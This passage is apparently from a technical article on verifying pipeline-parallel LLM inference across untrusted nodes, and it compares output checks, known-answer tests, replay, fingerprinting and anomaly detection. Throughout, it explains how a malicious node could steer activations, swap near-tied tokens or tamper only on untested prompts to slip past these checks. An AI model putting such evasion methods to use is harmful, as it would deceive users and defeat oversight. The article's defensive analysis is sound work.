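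In another experiment, they gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue, which is closer to the case of a node that tampers briefly and then stops. The model openly corrected itself only 7% to 13.5% of the time, although about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The measure misses silent recoveries, so the true recovery rate may be higher. But these were blatant changes of subject, and a plausible wrong number is much harder for a model to detect.

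### How the node's position matters

Node 1 can replace the user's prompt with one its operator chooses, such as the same prompt with an instruction removed. It then runs its layers correctly on the new prompt and sends on the result. All later activations are exactly those an untampered model would produce for that prompt, so the answer is fluent and consistent.

Careless tampering is easiest to see at the start of the pipeline. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting the first layer left the model almost unable to predict the next token.

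The middle layers were much more robust. Lad and colleagues report that models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after such changes. They credit this partly to the residual connections, which let information pass around a missing layer. Shrestha and colleagues found collapses in maths, but the two groups measured different things. Lad and colleagues counted correct predictions across a million tokens of general text, and a single wrong digit that can spoil a maths answer hardly changes that count. A middle node can therefore skip some of its work without much visible effect on ordinary writing.

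The middle layers are also a good place to steer the model. Lad and colleagues cite experiments in which steering worked best in the early to middle layers, and McKenzie and colleagues steered their five models at layers between 41% and 62% of the way through. If the same range works for GLM-5.2, nodes 3 and 4 hold those layers.

The last node has the most precise control if it also runs the output head, as in the design Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) describes. Its operator can then replace any token, and the honest nodes continue from the replacement.

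If the client runs the head, the last node can still alter $h_6$, and the head computes the scores from the altered value without any honest layers processing it first. But no other node stores $h_6$ in its cache, so the change can affect other nodes only by changing which tokens are generated. A change by node 1 can enter the caches of all five nodes after it.

### What a node cannot control

Unless a node is last in the chain, its changes pass through later layers on honest nodes, which it cannot alter. To guarantee a specific token at a specific position, the operator of node 3 would also have to run the 39 layers of nodes 4 to 6.

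Steering avoids that work but is less precise. McKenzie and colleagues had to set the strength separately for each subject, because a single setting turned some answers into gibberish and barely affected others. This would seriously hinder an attacker who wants a particular password or payment address in the text, but one who only wants a product to sound a little better may not need much precision.

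### Speculative decoding as a possible warning

Shard's coordinator runs a small draft model, GLM-4-9B, to generate the next few tokens. It sends them through the chain together, and the last node returns the large model's token for each position. The coordinator accepts the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, where it uses the large model's token instead. Suppose the draft is "take two tablets every four hours" and the large model's tokens match it through "every", but its next token is "six". Counting each word as a token, the coordinator gets five tokens, "take two tablets every six", from one trip through the chain. The draft model then continues from "six".

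leyten describes this as the large model verifying the draft, and the checking goes only in that direction. If a dishonest node caused the "six", the coordinator would accept it just the same.

The coordinator could, however, count the disagreements. This is attractive because a user who runs the coordinator also controls the draft model, and the comparison requires no extra computation. The count should expose crude tampering. If a node sent random values, the chain's choices would match almost none of the draft model's suggestions, and generation would slow to about one token per trip.

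A small change would be much harder to spot, because the draft model and the full model routinely disagree even when every node is honest. In July 2026, a user posted measurements of GLM-5.2 on NVIDIA's developer forum, under the title *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark*. Using a different drafting method from Shard's, the user measured an average accepted length of 3.0 to 3.2 tokens, compared with 3.3 to 3.6 in someone else's run of the same configuration. The user attributed the difference to the workload. At about three tokens per trip, a 500-token answer takes around 160 trips, and many of them may end in a disagreement. One altered dose might add one more disagreement, or none if the draft model happens to suggest the same wrong number.

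The draft model is also most likely to be wrong about rare facts and difficult calculations, where the user most needs the large model. An alarm would have to allow for the normal rate of disagreement on each kind of task, and it would still mainly catch large, sustained changes. Comparing the two models can therefore help find faulty nodes with little extra compute, but it can't show which model is right about a single token. If the coordinator used the draft model's token at every disagreement, the user would get the small model's answers.

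## Why checking the finished text is not enough

Suppose someone asks the GLM-5.2 chain for a medicine's dose, and it answers 50 mg when an honest chain would have answered 5 mg. The easiest defence to set up is an output check, a test that looks only at the finished text or the probabilities of its tokens. Output checks work the same way however many machines produced the answer, and are good at catching a node that sends garbage or a provider that runs a much smaller model.

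Checks on the finished text do much worse against partial corruption, for four reasons. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so there is no reference text to compare with. Honest runs also differ, because sampling is random and different hardware rounds numbers differently. A node can tamper rarely, or only in response to content that the tests lack. And all the stages produce the text together, so a wrong answer does not show which stage deviated.

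### Reading the answer

Readers catch gross failures. In August 2025, bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded some of Claude's answers. Users got Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts, and code with obvious syntax errors (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025, *DiFR*). A pipeline node that sent random activations would cause failures at least as visible as these.

The wrong dose is harder to spot because "50 mg" fits the sentence as well as "5 mg" does, so a reader can only catch the error if they already know the dose. Steered text is even harder to detect. If a node makes the model describe one company's product slightly more favorably, the answer may be one that an untampered model could have given on another run. Reading it more closely won't help, since the only thing wrong is how the chain produced it.

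Software can pick up patterns of style that people overlook, which can reveal a different model but apparently not a lower-precision copy of the right one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a copy with 8-bit weights. Across four models and four kinds of classifier, with 10,000 training texts per version, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about what guessing would give. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% on texts from unrelated models and about 80% on larger and smaller models of one family.

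Cai and colleagues also asked the models what they were. The models usually gave the correct family name, but gave correct details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

### Asking questions with known answers

A user who cannot judge real answers can mix in questions whose answers they already know. If a node alters a share $f$ of requests at random, and every altered test answer is recognisably wrong, then $n$ test questions all miss the tampering with probability

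$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - f)^n.$$

If a node alters a fraction $f = 1\%$ of requests and the user sends $n = 100$ test questions, the probability of missing the tampering is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. To detect it with 95% probability, the user needs $0.99^n \le 0.05$, which takes 299 questions. The number needed is roughly three divided by the tampering rate, so detecting a node that alters one request in a thousand takes about 3,000 questions.

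These figures assume every request uses the same chain of nodes. If the system picks new nodes for each request, and 26% of chains include a malicious node, as in the earlier example, about 0.26% of responses are altered. The user would need to ask over 1,100 questions.

Even that is optimistic, because models also make mistakes when no one has tampered with them. Suppose the model normally gets 10% of the test questions wrong. In a set of 100, the number of wrong answers will typically vary between 7 and 13, so one more caused by tampering will not stand out. The tester can avoid this by using only questions that the model always gets right, but these tend to be easy, and an attacker may gain more by altering the answers to hard questions.

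The Anthropic bugs show this in practice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the first bug sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, a test of 100 questions would miss the problem 45% of the time, even if every misrouted request gave a clearly wrong answer. InfoQ (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users had trouble while others saw nothing unusual, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic had full access to its servers and nobody was trying to hide anything, but its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", as quoted by Willison in *Anthropic*. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

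An attacker can also choose which requests to alter. In the formula, $f$ is the share of *test* requests that the node alters. If a node changes only answers about one company, and no test question mentions that company, then $f = 0$ and the probability of a miss is $1^n = 1$, however many questions the test includes.

Cai and colleagues describe a related trick where a provider recognises well-known benchmark questions and runs the right model only for those. The operator of a pipeline node can often read the prompt, so they could do the same. New test questions that resemble the user's own requests would be harder to recognise, but they still wouldn't catch an attacker who tampers only when a prompt contains something the tester didn't think to include.

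Average scores on a long benchmark, which also rely on known answers, expose a much weaker model but are less useful for detecting small changes. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B scored 88.4% on school maths problems with its original weights and 87.5% with 8-bit weights, while repeated runs of the same version varied by nearly two points. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot expose a provider that secretly switches models or sends only some requests to a cheaper one.

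### Letting other models score the answers

Known answers can be used to check only the test questions. Proof of Quality is meant to judge ordinary answers as well, by having other nodes score them. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a few evaluator nodes each score an answer from 0 to 10. The network combines their scores, and the result affects how much it pays the node that wrote the answer.

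In the test, five small language models answered 400 reading-comprehension and summarisation tasks, and five even smaller models evaluated the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The best evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with a standard measure of quality on the questions, but only 0.52 on the summaries (1 would be perfect agreement). Another evaluator had a correlation of −0.64 on the questions, so it tended to give worse answers higher scores. Taking the median of all five scores kept this evaluator from distorting the combined score much.

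Real requests come without reference answers. Even with a reference, a small but serious change barely lowers a similarity score. The study's quality measure, F1, counts the words that two texts share. If the reference is "take 5 mg twice daily with food" and the answer is "take 50 mg twice daily with food", six of the seven words match, and the answer scores 8.6 out of 10.

Tian and colleagues studied a threat model in which attackers submit false scores as evaluators but do not alter the answers. The rewards in their system also take speed into account, so the fast TinyLlama earned an average of 0.630 per job, while a Llama model with more than twice the F1 score earned 0.682. This may be a sensible way to pay for cheap, adequate answers, but it provides little evidence about whether each stage of a pipeline ran correctly.

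### Comparing answers from different nodes

Gaia is a network in which people run whole language models at home and offer them to the public. To find dishonest nodes, *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy et al., 2025) proposes that validators send the same question to all the nodes that should be running a given model. The validators then turn each answer into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and flag any node whose embeddings lie far from the rest.

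The experiment used three models and asked each one 20 factual questions 25 times. The distance between two models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter among one model's own answers. But by the paper's formulas, the distance adds up the differences over all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter averages over them, so the two are on different scales. Dividing the ratios by $\sqrt{1536}$, or about 39, corrects for this and gives roughly 0.8 to 1.7. With 25 repeats per question, the averages are still precise enough to tell these models apart, but a single answer is weaker evidence than the published ratios suggest.

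The distances also seem to reflect wording as much as content. The largest was for the question "Who wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'?", on which the models presumably agreed. In a second experiment, two nodes ran the same model with different reference material, one set about Paris and the other about London. Their answers were only 0.09 apart on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for different models. A network that looks for outliers in these distances would probably detect a node running the wrong model, but changing one number in a paragraph may barely change the embedding.

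The method also assumes that most nodes are honest. Like any set of test questions, it cannot expose a node that answers the validators correctly but alters something else.

### Running the whole request again

A user could send the real request through a second chain and compare the two answers. This also checks content that no test question covers. If the system picks both chains independently, and each has a 26% chance of including a malicious node, there is about a 7% chance that both do. Even then, the attackers would have to produce the same false answer to avoid detection.

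Running a prompt twice and comparing the outputs works well for short answers, such as one dose or one date. Longer outputs rarely match, even when every node is honest. If the nodes sample tokens at random, the two texts will soon differ. Greedy decoding should prevent this, but in practice rounding differences change the choice between nearly tied tokens often enough to make the comparison unreliable.

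*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) measured the size of this effect. The study ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, produced differing texts across the setups for over 90% of 500 maths problems. This fell to 2.2% with FP32, which uses 32 bits and rounds much more finely.

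The differences often went well beyond wording. Both columns of the table give standard deviations across the 12 setups, using BF16, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy (percentage points) | Length of an answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 211 |
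| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Changing one early token can change the rest of the text. In one example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%. In another run, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from that word on.

Other measurements also found that the same prompt can produce different texts. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial providers, and none of the greedy answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared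 three types of data-centre card. Between 31% and 100% of problems gave different texts on at least two of them, depending on the model and the benchmark.

A mismatch between two long answers is weak evidence of tampering, because honest runs can also differ in wording. The user can compare the facts instead of the exact words, but with reasoning models even the final answers of honest runs can differ. If one chain of nodes gives 5 mg and the other 50 mg, the user at least knows not to rely on either, and a third run may resolve the disagreement.

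Exact comparison is possible if everyone controls the hardware and software tightly enough. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of graphics card and identical software, in which every result matched to the last bit. Small deviations remained between different types of card. Cooper and colleagues went further by fixing the order of additions in most of the card's calculations. On three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this eliminated the differences between card types in 11 of 12 tests. In the twelfth, the output for one problem differed by a single token, but the final answer was the same.

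This is promising for networks of mixed hardware, but nobody has shown it on a model of GLM-5.2's size split across consumer cards. The second run must also use exactly the same input. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama-3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so runs on different days could diverge for that reason alone.

Rerunning the full model to check every answer is also prohibitively expensive, according to *TensorCommitments*. Using a second chain of machines doubles the cost of each request, and a user with a trusted machine big enough to run the whole model would not need the chain at all.

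### Checking the probabilities of the tokens

A verifier who has the whole model can feed the original answer through it in one pass, as in prefill, and see what scores the model gives at each position. The verifier always uses the tokens that the user received, so there is no second answer that could diverge from the first. Prefill is also faster than generation, by a factor of three to five according to Karvonen and colleagues.

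The company Inference.net uses this idea to check a network of up to 10,000 graphics cards whose owners can join without permission. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes the method. With each token, the node also returns the model's top candidates and their log probabilities. The verifier picks ten positions at random, recomputes the candidates there, and keeps those that appear in both lists. It then compares the two sets of log probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how differently two samples are distributed on a scale from 0 to 1.

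The company tested LOGIC with 10,000 prompts on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Honest nodes scored above 0.999 on two types of graphics card. Nodes that secretly ran a model with 1 billion parameters scored about 0.006, and nodes with 8-bit weights scored about 0.15. The 8-bit nodes would have passed at the usual threshold of 0.05, but LOGIC rejects anything below 0.95, which the honest nodes still cleared. These are the vendor's own results and cover only one small model, but the separation is wide, and checking ten positions took less than a second.

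Checking random positions will probably miss a single altered token. If a verifier checks ten random positions in a 500-token answer, it has only a 2% chance of checking the altered one. Suppose a node changes "5" to "50" and then computes everything else honestly. At every later position, the verifier's input already contains "50", just as the chain's did, so the probabilities match. A node that steered the whole answer would be much more likely to be caught.

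Singh concedes that a very close imitation of the right model might pass, but argues that it would then be "effectively equivalent in behavior for those contexts". This is a fair point about an operator who only wants to save electricity, but it does little to address an attacker who behaves differently in contexts that the verifier didn't sample.

Karvonen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that LOGIC compares lists of probabilities but doesn't test whether the node chose its tokens from those lists. Someone could write any text, run the correct model on it, and report probabilities that match perfectly. In a pipeline, this matters most if the last node runs the output head.

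Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes that gap. Many inference programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the random numbers come from a seed that the client chose, the verifier can generate the same ones and work out which token an honest node would have picked. The check then measures by how much the token in the answer lost:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_t + T g_t),$$

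where $t$ is the token in the answer, $\hat{t}$ is the verifier's choice, $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ is its random number, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness counts. If the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. Their method reliably detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took several thousand because even a node with slightly wrong settings usually picks the right token. Checking a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens can show whether a node is generally running the right model, but they point out that this verifies the batch as a whole and not each answer in it.

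A token with an unusually large $\delta$ could still reveal a single alteration. In the earlier example, the model gives "safe" 60% and "unsafe" 30%. With greedy decoding, a node that forces "unsafe" leaves a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.3) \approx 0.69$. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the type of card typically shifts the gap between the top two tokens by only 0.06, so a verifier who examined each token would have good reason to be suspicious. But about 1% of positions in their tests were within 0.1 of a tie. At that rate, a 500-token answer has around five positions where swapping the top two tokens would look like ordinary rounding.

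This is the strongest output check available, and a client can prepare for it by choosing greedy decoding or supplying the seed. However, someone trustworthy has to run all 78 layers of GLM-5.2 for the answers that matter, so it is hardly a check on the text alone.

### What a Shard receipt records

Shard produces a receipt for every run. According to leyten, the receipt lists the graphics cards' identity numbers, internet addresses and regions, the round-trip times between them, and a hash of the output tokens. A hash is a short code calculated from data, so changing even one token would almost certainly change the hash.

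The hash lets anyone confirm that a given text is the one the receipt describes, but not that the text is right. An answer of "50 mg" can be hashed just as well as the correct answer of "5 mg". If someone repeats the run on trustworthy machines and gets the same hash, that is good evidence that both runs were correct. A different hash is hard to interpret, because a single flip between two nearly tied tokens is enough to change it.

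The receipt also includes a check that Shard's speed-ups did not alter the output. For gpt-oss-120B, this compares the tokens from the fast, overlapping mode with those from a simpler mode that waits for each step. This is a useful test of the software, but if both runs go through the same nodes and one node makes the same alteration each time, the tokens will still match. The receipts are still useful evidence that the machines were far apart and ran at the stated speed.

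### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without knowing how the nodes produced it, so the check works even if every node in the chain is malicious. If a model's output gives 8,633 as 89 × 97, one multiplication shows whether that is correct. A program can also check a filled-in sudoku, a schedule that must avoid clashes, or a mathematical proof written in a language that a computer can verify.

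*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this to other kinds of output by having the AI attach a certificate that a machine can verify. If someone can state the required property precisely, this protects better than any of the statistical tests, but it covers only that property. For example, a program can verify that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one the user needed.

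Code is the most important in-between case, because tests can run it but usually cover only part of what it should do. Suppose a user asks for a function that shows customers their invoices, and an honest chain would write this:

```python
def get_invoice(user, number):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    if invoice is None or invoice.owner != user:
        return "not found"
    return invoice
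```

A dishonest node gets the model to leave out the ownership check, `or invoice.owner != user`. The user's two tests check that a customer can get their own invoice and that asking for a number that doesn't exist returns "not found". The altered function passes both, but it lets any customer read anyone's invoice by trying other numbers.

A third test, in which one customer asks for another's invoice, would expose this flaw, but the user has to think of that test and of one for every other weakness that might matter. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that tests of required behaviour may never exercise the parts that matter for security, and recommends separate tests with hostile inputs.

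Models often leave security gaps in code without any tampering. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, without mentioning security in the instructions. The agents' code passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code on only 25%. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the agent that solved the most tasks left security flaws in 79% of its working solutions. Both studies concentrate on tasks where security is easy to get wrong, so flaws are probably less common in everyday code.

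These figures mean that code that passes its tests may well be insecure even if nobody tampered with it. A user who finds the missing ownership check can't tell from the code alone whether someone caused it on purpose, because models often make this mistake without any tampering.

### Which node was it?

Even when a check proves that an answer is wrong, it doesn't show which of the six nodes caused the error. An error at node 2 and an error at node 5 can both lead to the same "50 mg". A verifier who ran the whole model and compared only the tokens would know that the chain had deviated, but not at which node.

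Replacing one node at a time and repeating the request until the error disappears can identify a broken card that fails every time, but it is unreliable when tampering is rare. Suppose node 5 alters 1% of requests at random, and the user starts by replacing node 2, which is honest. The repeated request has a 99% chance of returning a correct answer, which would lead the user to blame node 2. To distinguish the honest node from the tampering one, someone has to compare what each node received with what it sent on.

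## Checking each stage by running it again

If node 3 caused the wrong dose, the evidence is in the activations it sent to node 4. Anyone with the model's public weights can run node 3's layers on the same input and compare the result with what node 3 sent. The verifier, meaning whoever runs this replay, does not need to know the right dose. The replay uses the user's real request, so a node gains nothing by behaving well only on test questions.

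### The procedure

1. While the chain answers the request, the coordinator records what crosses each boundary, for every token of the prompt and the answer. It can save the activations in full or save fingerprints, which are short summaries for later comparison.
2. To check node $j$, the verifier gets that node's input, $\tilde{h}_{j-1}$, from the record.
3. A machine that the user trusts runs $M_j$ on this input.
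4. The verifier compares the result with what node $j$ sent, for example by the relative distance

$$\frac{\lVert \tilde{h}_j - M_j(\tilde{h}_{j-1}) \rVert}{\lVert M_j(\tilde{h}_{j-1}) \rVert}.$$

5. If the distance is within a tolerance that allows for honest rounding differences, the stage passes. Otherwise the client can discard the answer.

The record has to cover the prompt as well as the answer, because errors from prefill stay in the later nodes' KV caches. A replay from the first token of the prompt computes its own keys and values, so it does not rely on any node's cache.

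The verifier must also check both ends of the chain. Node 1's input must match the tokens that the user sent and received, in case node 1 replaced the prompt. The tokens in the answer must follow from $h_6$, because Karvonen and colleagues' objection to LOGIC also applies to matching activations. If all six stages pass and both ends match, the answer is the model's own, apart from any deviation the tolerance allowed.

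A fingerprint is enough for the comparison in step 4, but step 2 needs the full activations as input. For GLM-5.2, a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an answer of 500 produce about 56 MB of activations at each boundary, or 340 MB for $h_1$ to $h_6$. The verifier can avoid storing them by recomputing the input from the prompt, but must then run all the earlier stages too. If an earlier node tampered, the recomputed input will also differ from what node 4 received. An honest node 4 would have worked on the altered $\tilde{h}_3$, so it would seem to be at fault. For this reason, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, suggest using each node's actual input, and note that storing it takes much more space than storing fingerprints.

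### Why replay costs less than generation

The chain had to generate the answer one token at a time, but the verifier already has the full answer and can process every token in one parallel pass, as in prefill. The results are the same apart from rounding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier ones.

The single pass saves time because the card reads the weights from memory once instead of once per token, though it does nearly as much arithmetic. Suppose a stage has 10 billion parameters, which take up 20 GB, and the card reads 1,000 GB per second and does 100 trillion operations per second. Each decoding step then takes at least 20 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer takes at least 10 seconds. The replay needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so 600 tokens take about 0.12 seconds.

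The ratio changes with prompt length and the number of requests served at once. The table uses the same assumptions for a 500-token answer and leaves out the extra computation that attention requires in long texts.

| Prompt (tokens) | Requests served together | Generating, per request | Replaying | Replay as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10.0 s | 0.12 s | 1% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 10.8 s | 0.92 s | 8% |
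| 100 | 20 | 0.52 s | 0.12 s | 23% |
| 4,096 | 20 | 1.3 s | 0.92 s | 70% |

Serving 20 requests together lets them share each read of the weights, so generation takes less machine time per token and replay saves less. A long prompt also reduces the saving, because the original run already processed the prompt in parallel.

*VeriLLM* puts the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference, but its evidence for this number is inconsistent. The paper derives 1% from a formula that divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer. For its own test, with 512 tokens of prompt and 128 of answer, this formula gives 80%. The measured ratio is lower, at 2.6% (33 milliseconds for the verifiers' pass and 1,278 for inference), though the text also gives an average of 0.78%. Several verifiers work in parallel during those 33 milliseconds, so the total work is larger.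 Karvonen and colleagues report three to five times the throughput for prefill, which implies an overhead of 20% to 33%. A network that serves one short request at a time may get close to 1%, but operators of a busy one should plan for far more.

The single pass also lets a user replay an important answer at home on hardware much too small to generate it at a useful speed. With offloading, a replay loads each layer once, instead of once per token, and runs the whole text through it. One layer of GLM-5.2 takes about 6 GB in the format that Shard used, which fits on a 24 GB card. A fast drive, reading 5 GB per second, would need about 15 seconds to load the 13 layers of one stage and about a minute and a half to load the whole model, plus the time for the arithmetic.

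Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a machine prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly, would remove the need for a trusted replay, but they are still much too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

### When other nodes do the replaying

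A user with no suitable machine has to rely on someone else's to rerun a stage. *VeriLLM* uses other nodes that hold the same block of layers, so no verifier needs the whole model. A scheduler records the activations at every boundary between stages. Once the answer is complete, the scheduler sends each verifier the recorded input for one stage, and all the stages can be checked at the same time. Verification requests look the same as ordinary inference requests, which is meant to stop nodes from working carefully only when they act as verifiers.

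A lazy verifier could save electricity by approving everything, so each verifier has to commit to its own result before it sees what the original node sent. It must then reveal the numbers at randomly chosen positions, which it will not have if it skipped the work. The check also exposes the user's prompt to more strangers, because verifiers can read it from the activations.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers per token. When an Apple M4 and an RTX 5090 ran the same model, 1,240 of the numbers in one activation matched exactly, and only one had a different exponent (the part of a stored number that sets its rough size). When the RTX 5090 ran a compressed version of the model, 29 numbers matched exactly and 596 had different exponents. In a separate test with deliberate faults, the system detected lower precision, early stopping, forged outputs and lazy verifiers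 at least 99.8% of the time.

These are mostly ways of avoiding work, and they tend to change every token. An attacker who wants to change one dose may alter the activations of very few tokens. VeriLLM's verifiers reduce the differences at each token to one number, then average those numbers across tokens and compare the mean with the tolerance. In a text of 4,596 tokens, averaging divides the effect of a change at one token by 4,596. To catch partial corruption, verifiers should also check the largest difference at any single token, though this will raise more false alarms.

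The verifiers vote, so their honesty matters. One honest verifier would be enough if it could always prove an error to everyone else. VeriLLM lets a lone verifier submit a zero-knowledge proof, but according to the paper, such proofs often take hours per inference. For ordinary decisions, the current design assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest, but accepts that a small committee may not have an honest majority. If 30% of verifiers are malicious and the system picks five at random, the malicious ones will be the majority about 16% of the time.

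If the first committee rejects a node's work, the node can demand a second vote by a larger committee. This protects honest nodes from false accusations. It does less for a user who received a wrong answer that the first committee approved, because the node that produced the answer has no reason to appeal. A replay on the user's own machine avoids the vote.

### Comparing fingerprints

Full activations take a lot of space. For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, the final activations of 100,000 requests with 4,096 tokens each would fill 6.7 TB. If a provider keeps fingerprints instead, a verifier can still replay the text and check the results against them.

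TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025, keeps only the largest values. According to *VeriLLM*, it packs the top 128 values of the final layer's activations for every 32 tokens into a 258-byte fingerprint. The fingerprint is a polynomial with 128 coefficients, which is enough for it to return each of the 128 values when given that value's position. The verifier replays the text, finds the largest values in its own result and checks whether the polynomial gives nearly the same numbers at those positions. For the 100,000 requests above, the fingerprints take about 3.3 GB, roughly 2,000 times less than the full activations. For a model with activations half as long, the reduction would be about 1,000-fold.

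Comparing large values makes sense because rounding changes them little relative to their size. The method was built to catch a provider that swaps the model, changes the prompt or lowers the precision. Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as reduced precision. The selection also leaves out most of the data. For 32 tokens in GLM-5.2, TOPLOC would compare 128 of the 196,608 numbers at each boundary.

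Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, draws on all the numbers. It multiplies the activation by a random matrix $P$ that has $k$ rows, each a direction at right angles to the others. The result, $Ph$, has only $k$ numbers. If a node's activation differs from the replay by $d$, their fingerprints differ by $Pd$, and for random directions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pd \rVert^2 = \frac{k}{D}\,\lVert d \rVert^2,$$

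where $D$ is the length of the full activation. Small differences therefore stay small on average, and large ones stay large relative to them. With eight directions and two bytes per number, a GLM-5.2 activation would shrink from 12 KB to 16 bytes per token. So few directions give a noisy estimate for a single token, but the verifier can combine several tokens.

In tests on six combinations of model and configuration, Activation-DiFR needed two output tokens to identify 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, meaning it almost always gave a dishonest sample a worse score than an honest one. Token-DiFR needed up to 300 tokens. Activation-DiFR's fingerprints were also 25% to 75% smaller than those of earlier methods with similar accuracy. The method is attractive for catching operators who cut corners, because even a short answer provides enough evidence. These tests do not show how well it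 detects a change to one token, since a provider with 4-bit weights alters all of them.

Both methods were designed for a single provider, and TOPLOC takes its fingerprint at the end of the model, so the verifier has to run all 78 layers of GLM-5.2 to check it. Mathematically, each node could make a fingerprint at the boundary of its own stage, but the verifier would still need that stage's full input to replay it separately.

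*TensorCommitments* criticises last-layer fingerprints because the verifier must run the model again and see the activations. It instead audits selected layers using cryptographic commitments, which fix the activations in advance and let the verifier check parts of them later. The paper reports an overhead of 0.97% for the machine that proves its work and 0.12% for the verifier. Auditing only selected layers reduces the work of checking, but the result then depends on which layers the verifier selects.

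Any replay is harder with GLM-5.2 because a rounding difference can change which eight small networks a layer uses for a token. Karvonen and colleagues note that in some systems the choice also depends on the other requests processed at the same time. An honest node and an honest verifier could therefore use different weights for the same token and get clearly different activations. A developer would have to hold the choice of networks constant, or allow for changes in it, before treating a large difference as evidence of tampering.

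### A secret test instead of a replay

*SVIP*, a protocol by Sun, Li and colleagues, lets a user check a provider without running the large model. It uses a small test model, trained beforehand to perform a task on activations from the agreed model. The provider returns processed activations along with its text, and if the test model produces the expected result from them, they probably came from the agreed model. A secret makes that result hard for the provider to predict. Without the secret, the provider could train a small model to produce suitable activations.

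SVIP was built to catch a provider that runs a smaller model than the user asked for. Its test takes little compute and suits that purpose, because activations from a different model should look quite different. A pipeline node, however, can use the agreed model and change only part of its output. The activations may then still look like the agreed model's even though the answer is wrong. Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence that every stage ran as agreed than it is of which model ran.

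### Running averages instead of a replay

*SENTINEL* also avoids replay, by looking for activations that are unusual for a given stage. It was designed for training, where several machines run each stage on different examples. A trusted verifier between stages keeps a running average,

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{h}_t,$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average activation from the machines at that stage in step $t$. It compares each machine's activations with $m_{t-1}$ using four measures of distance, and flags the machine if any of them is outside the normal range. The verifier doesn't need the weights or a graphics card. It does need a period at the start when every machine is honest, so that it can learn what is normal.

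Most experiments trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines. A quarter of the machines at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at any one time. Some altered the activations they sent forward, while others altered the gradients, which are sent backward during training and used to adjust earlier layers. The table shows some of the results. The loss measures how badly the trained model predicts new text, so lower is better.

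| What malicious machines sent | Malicious machines caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations that were all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

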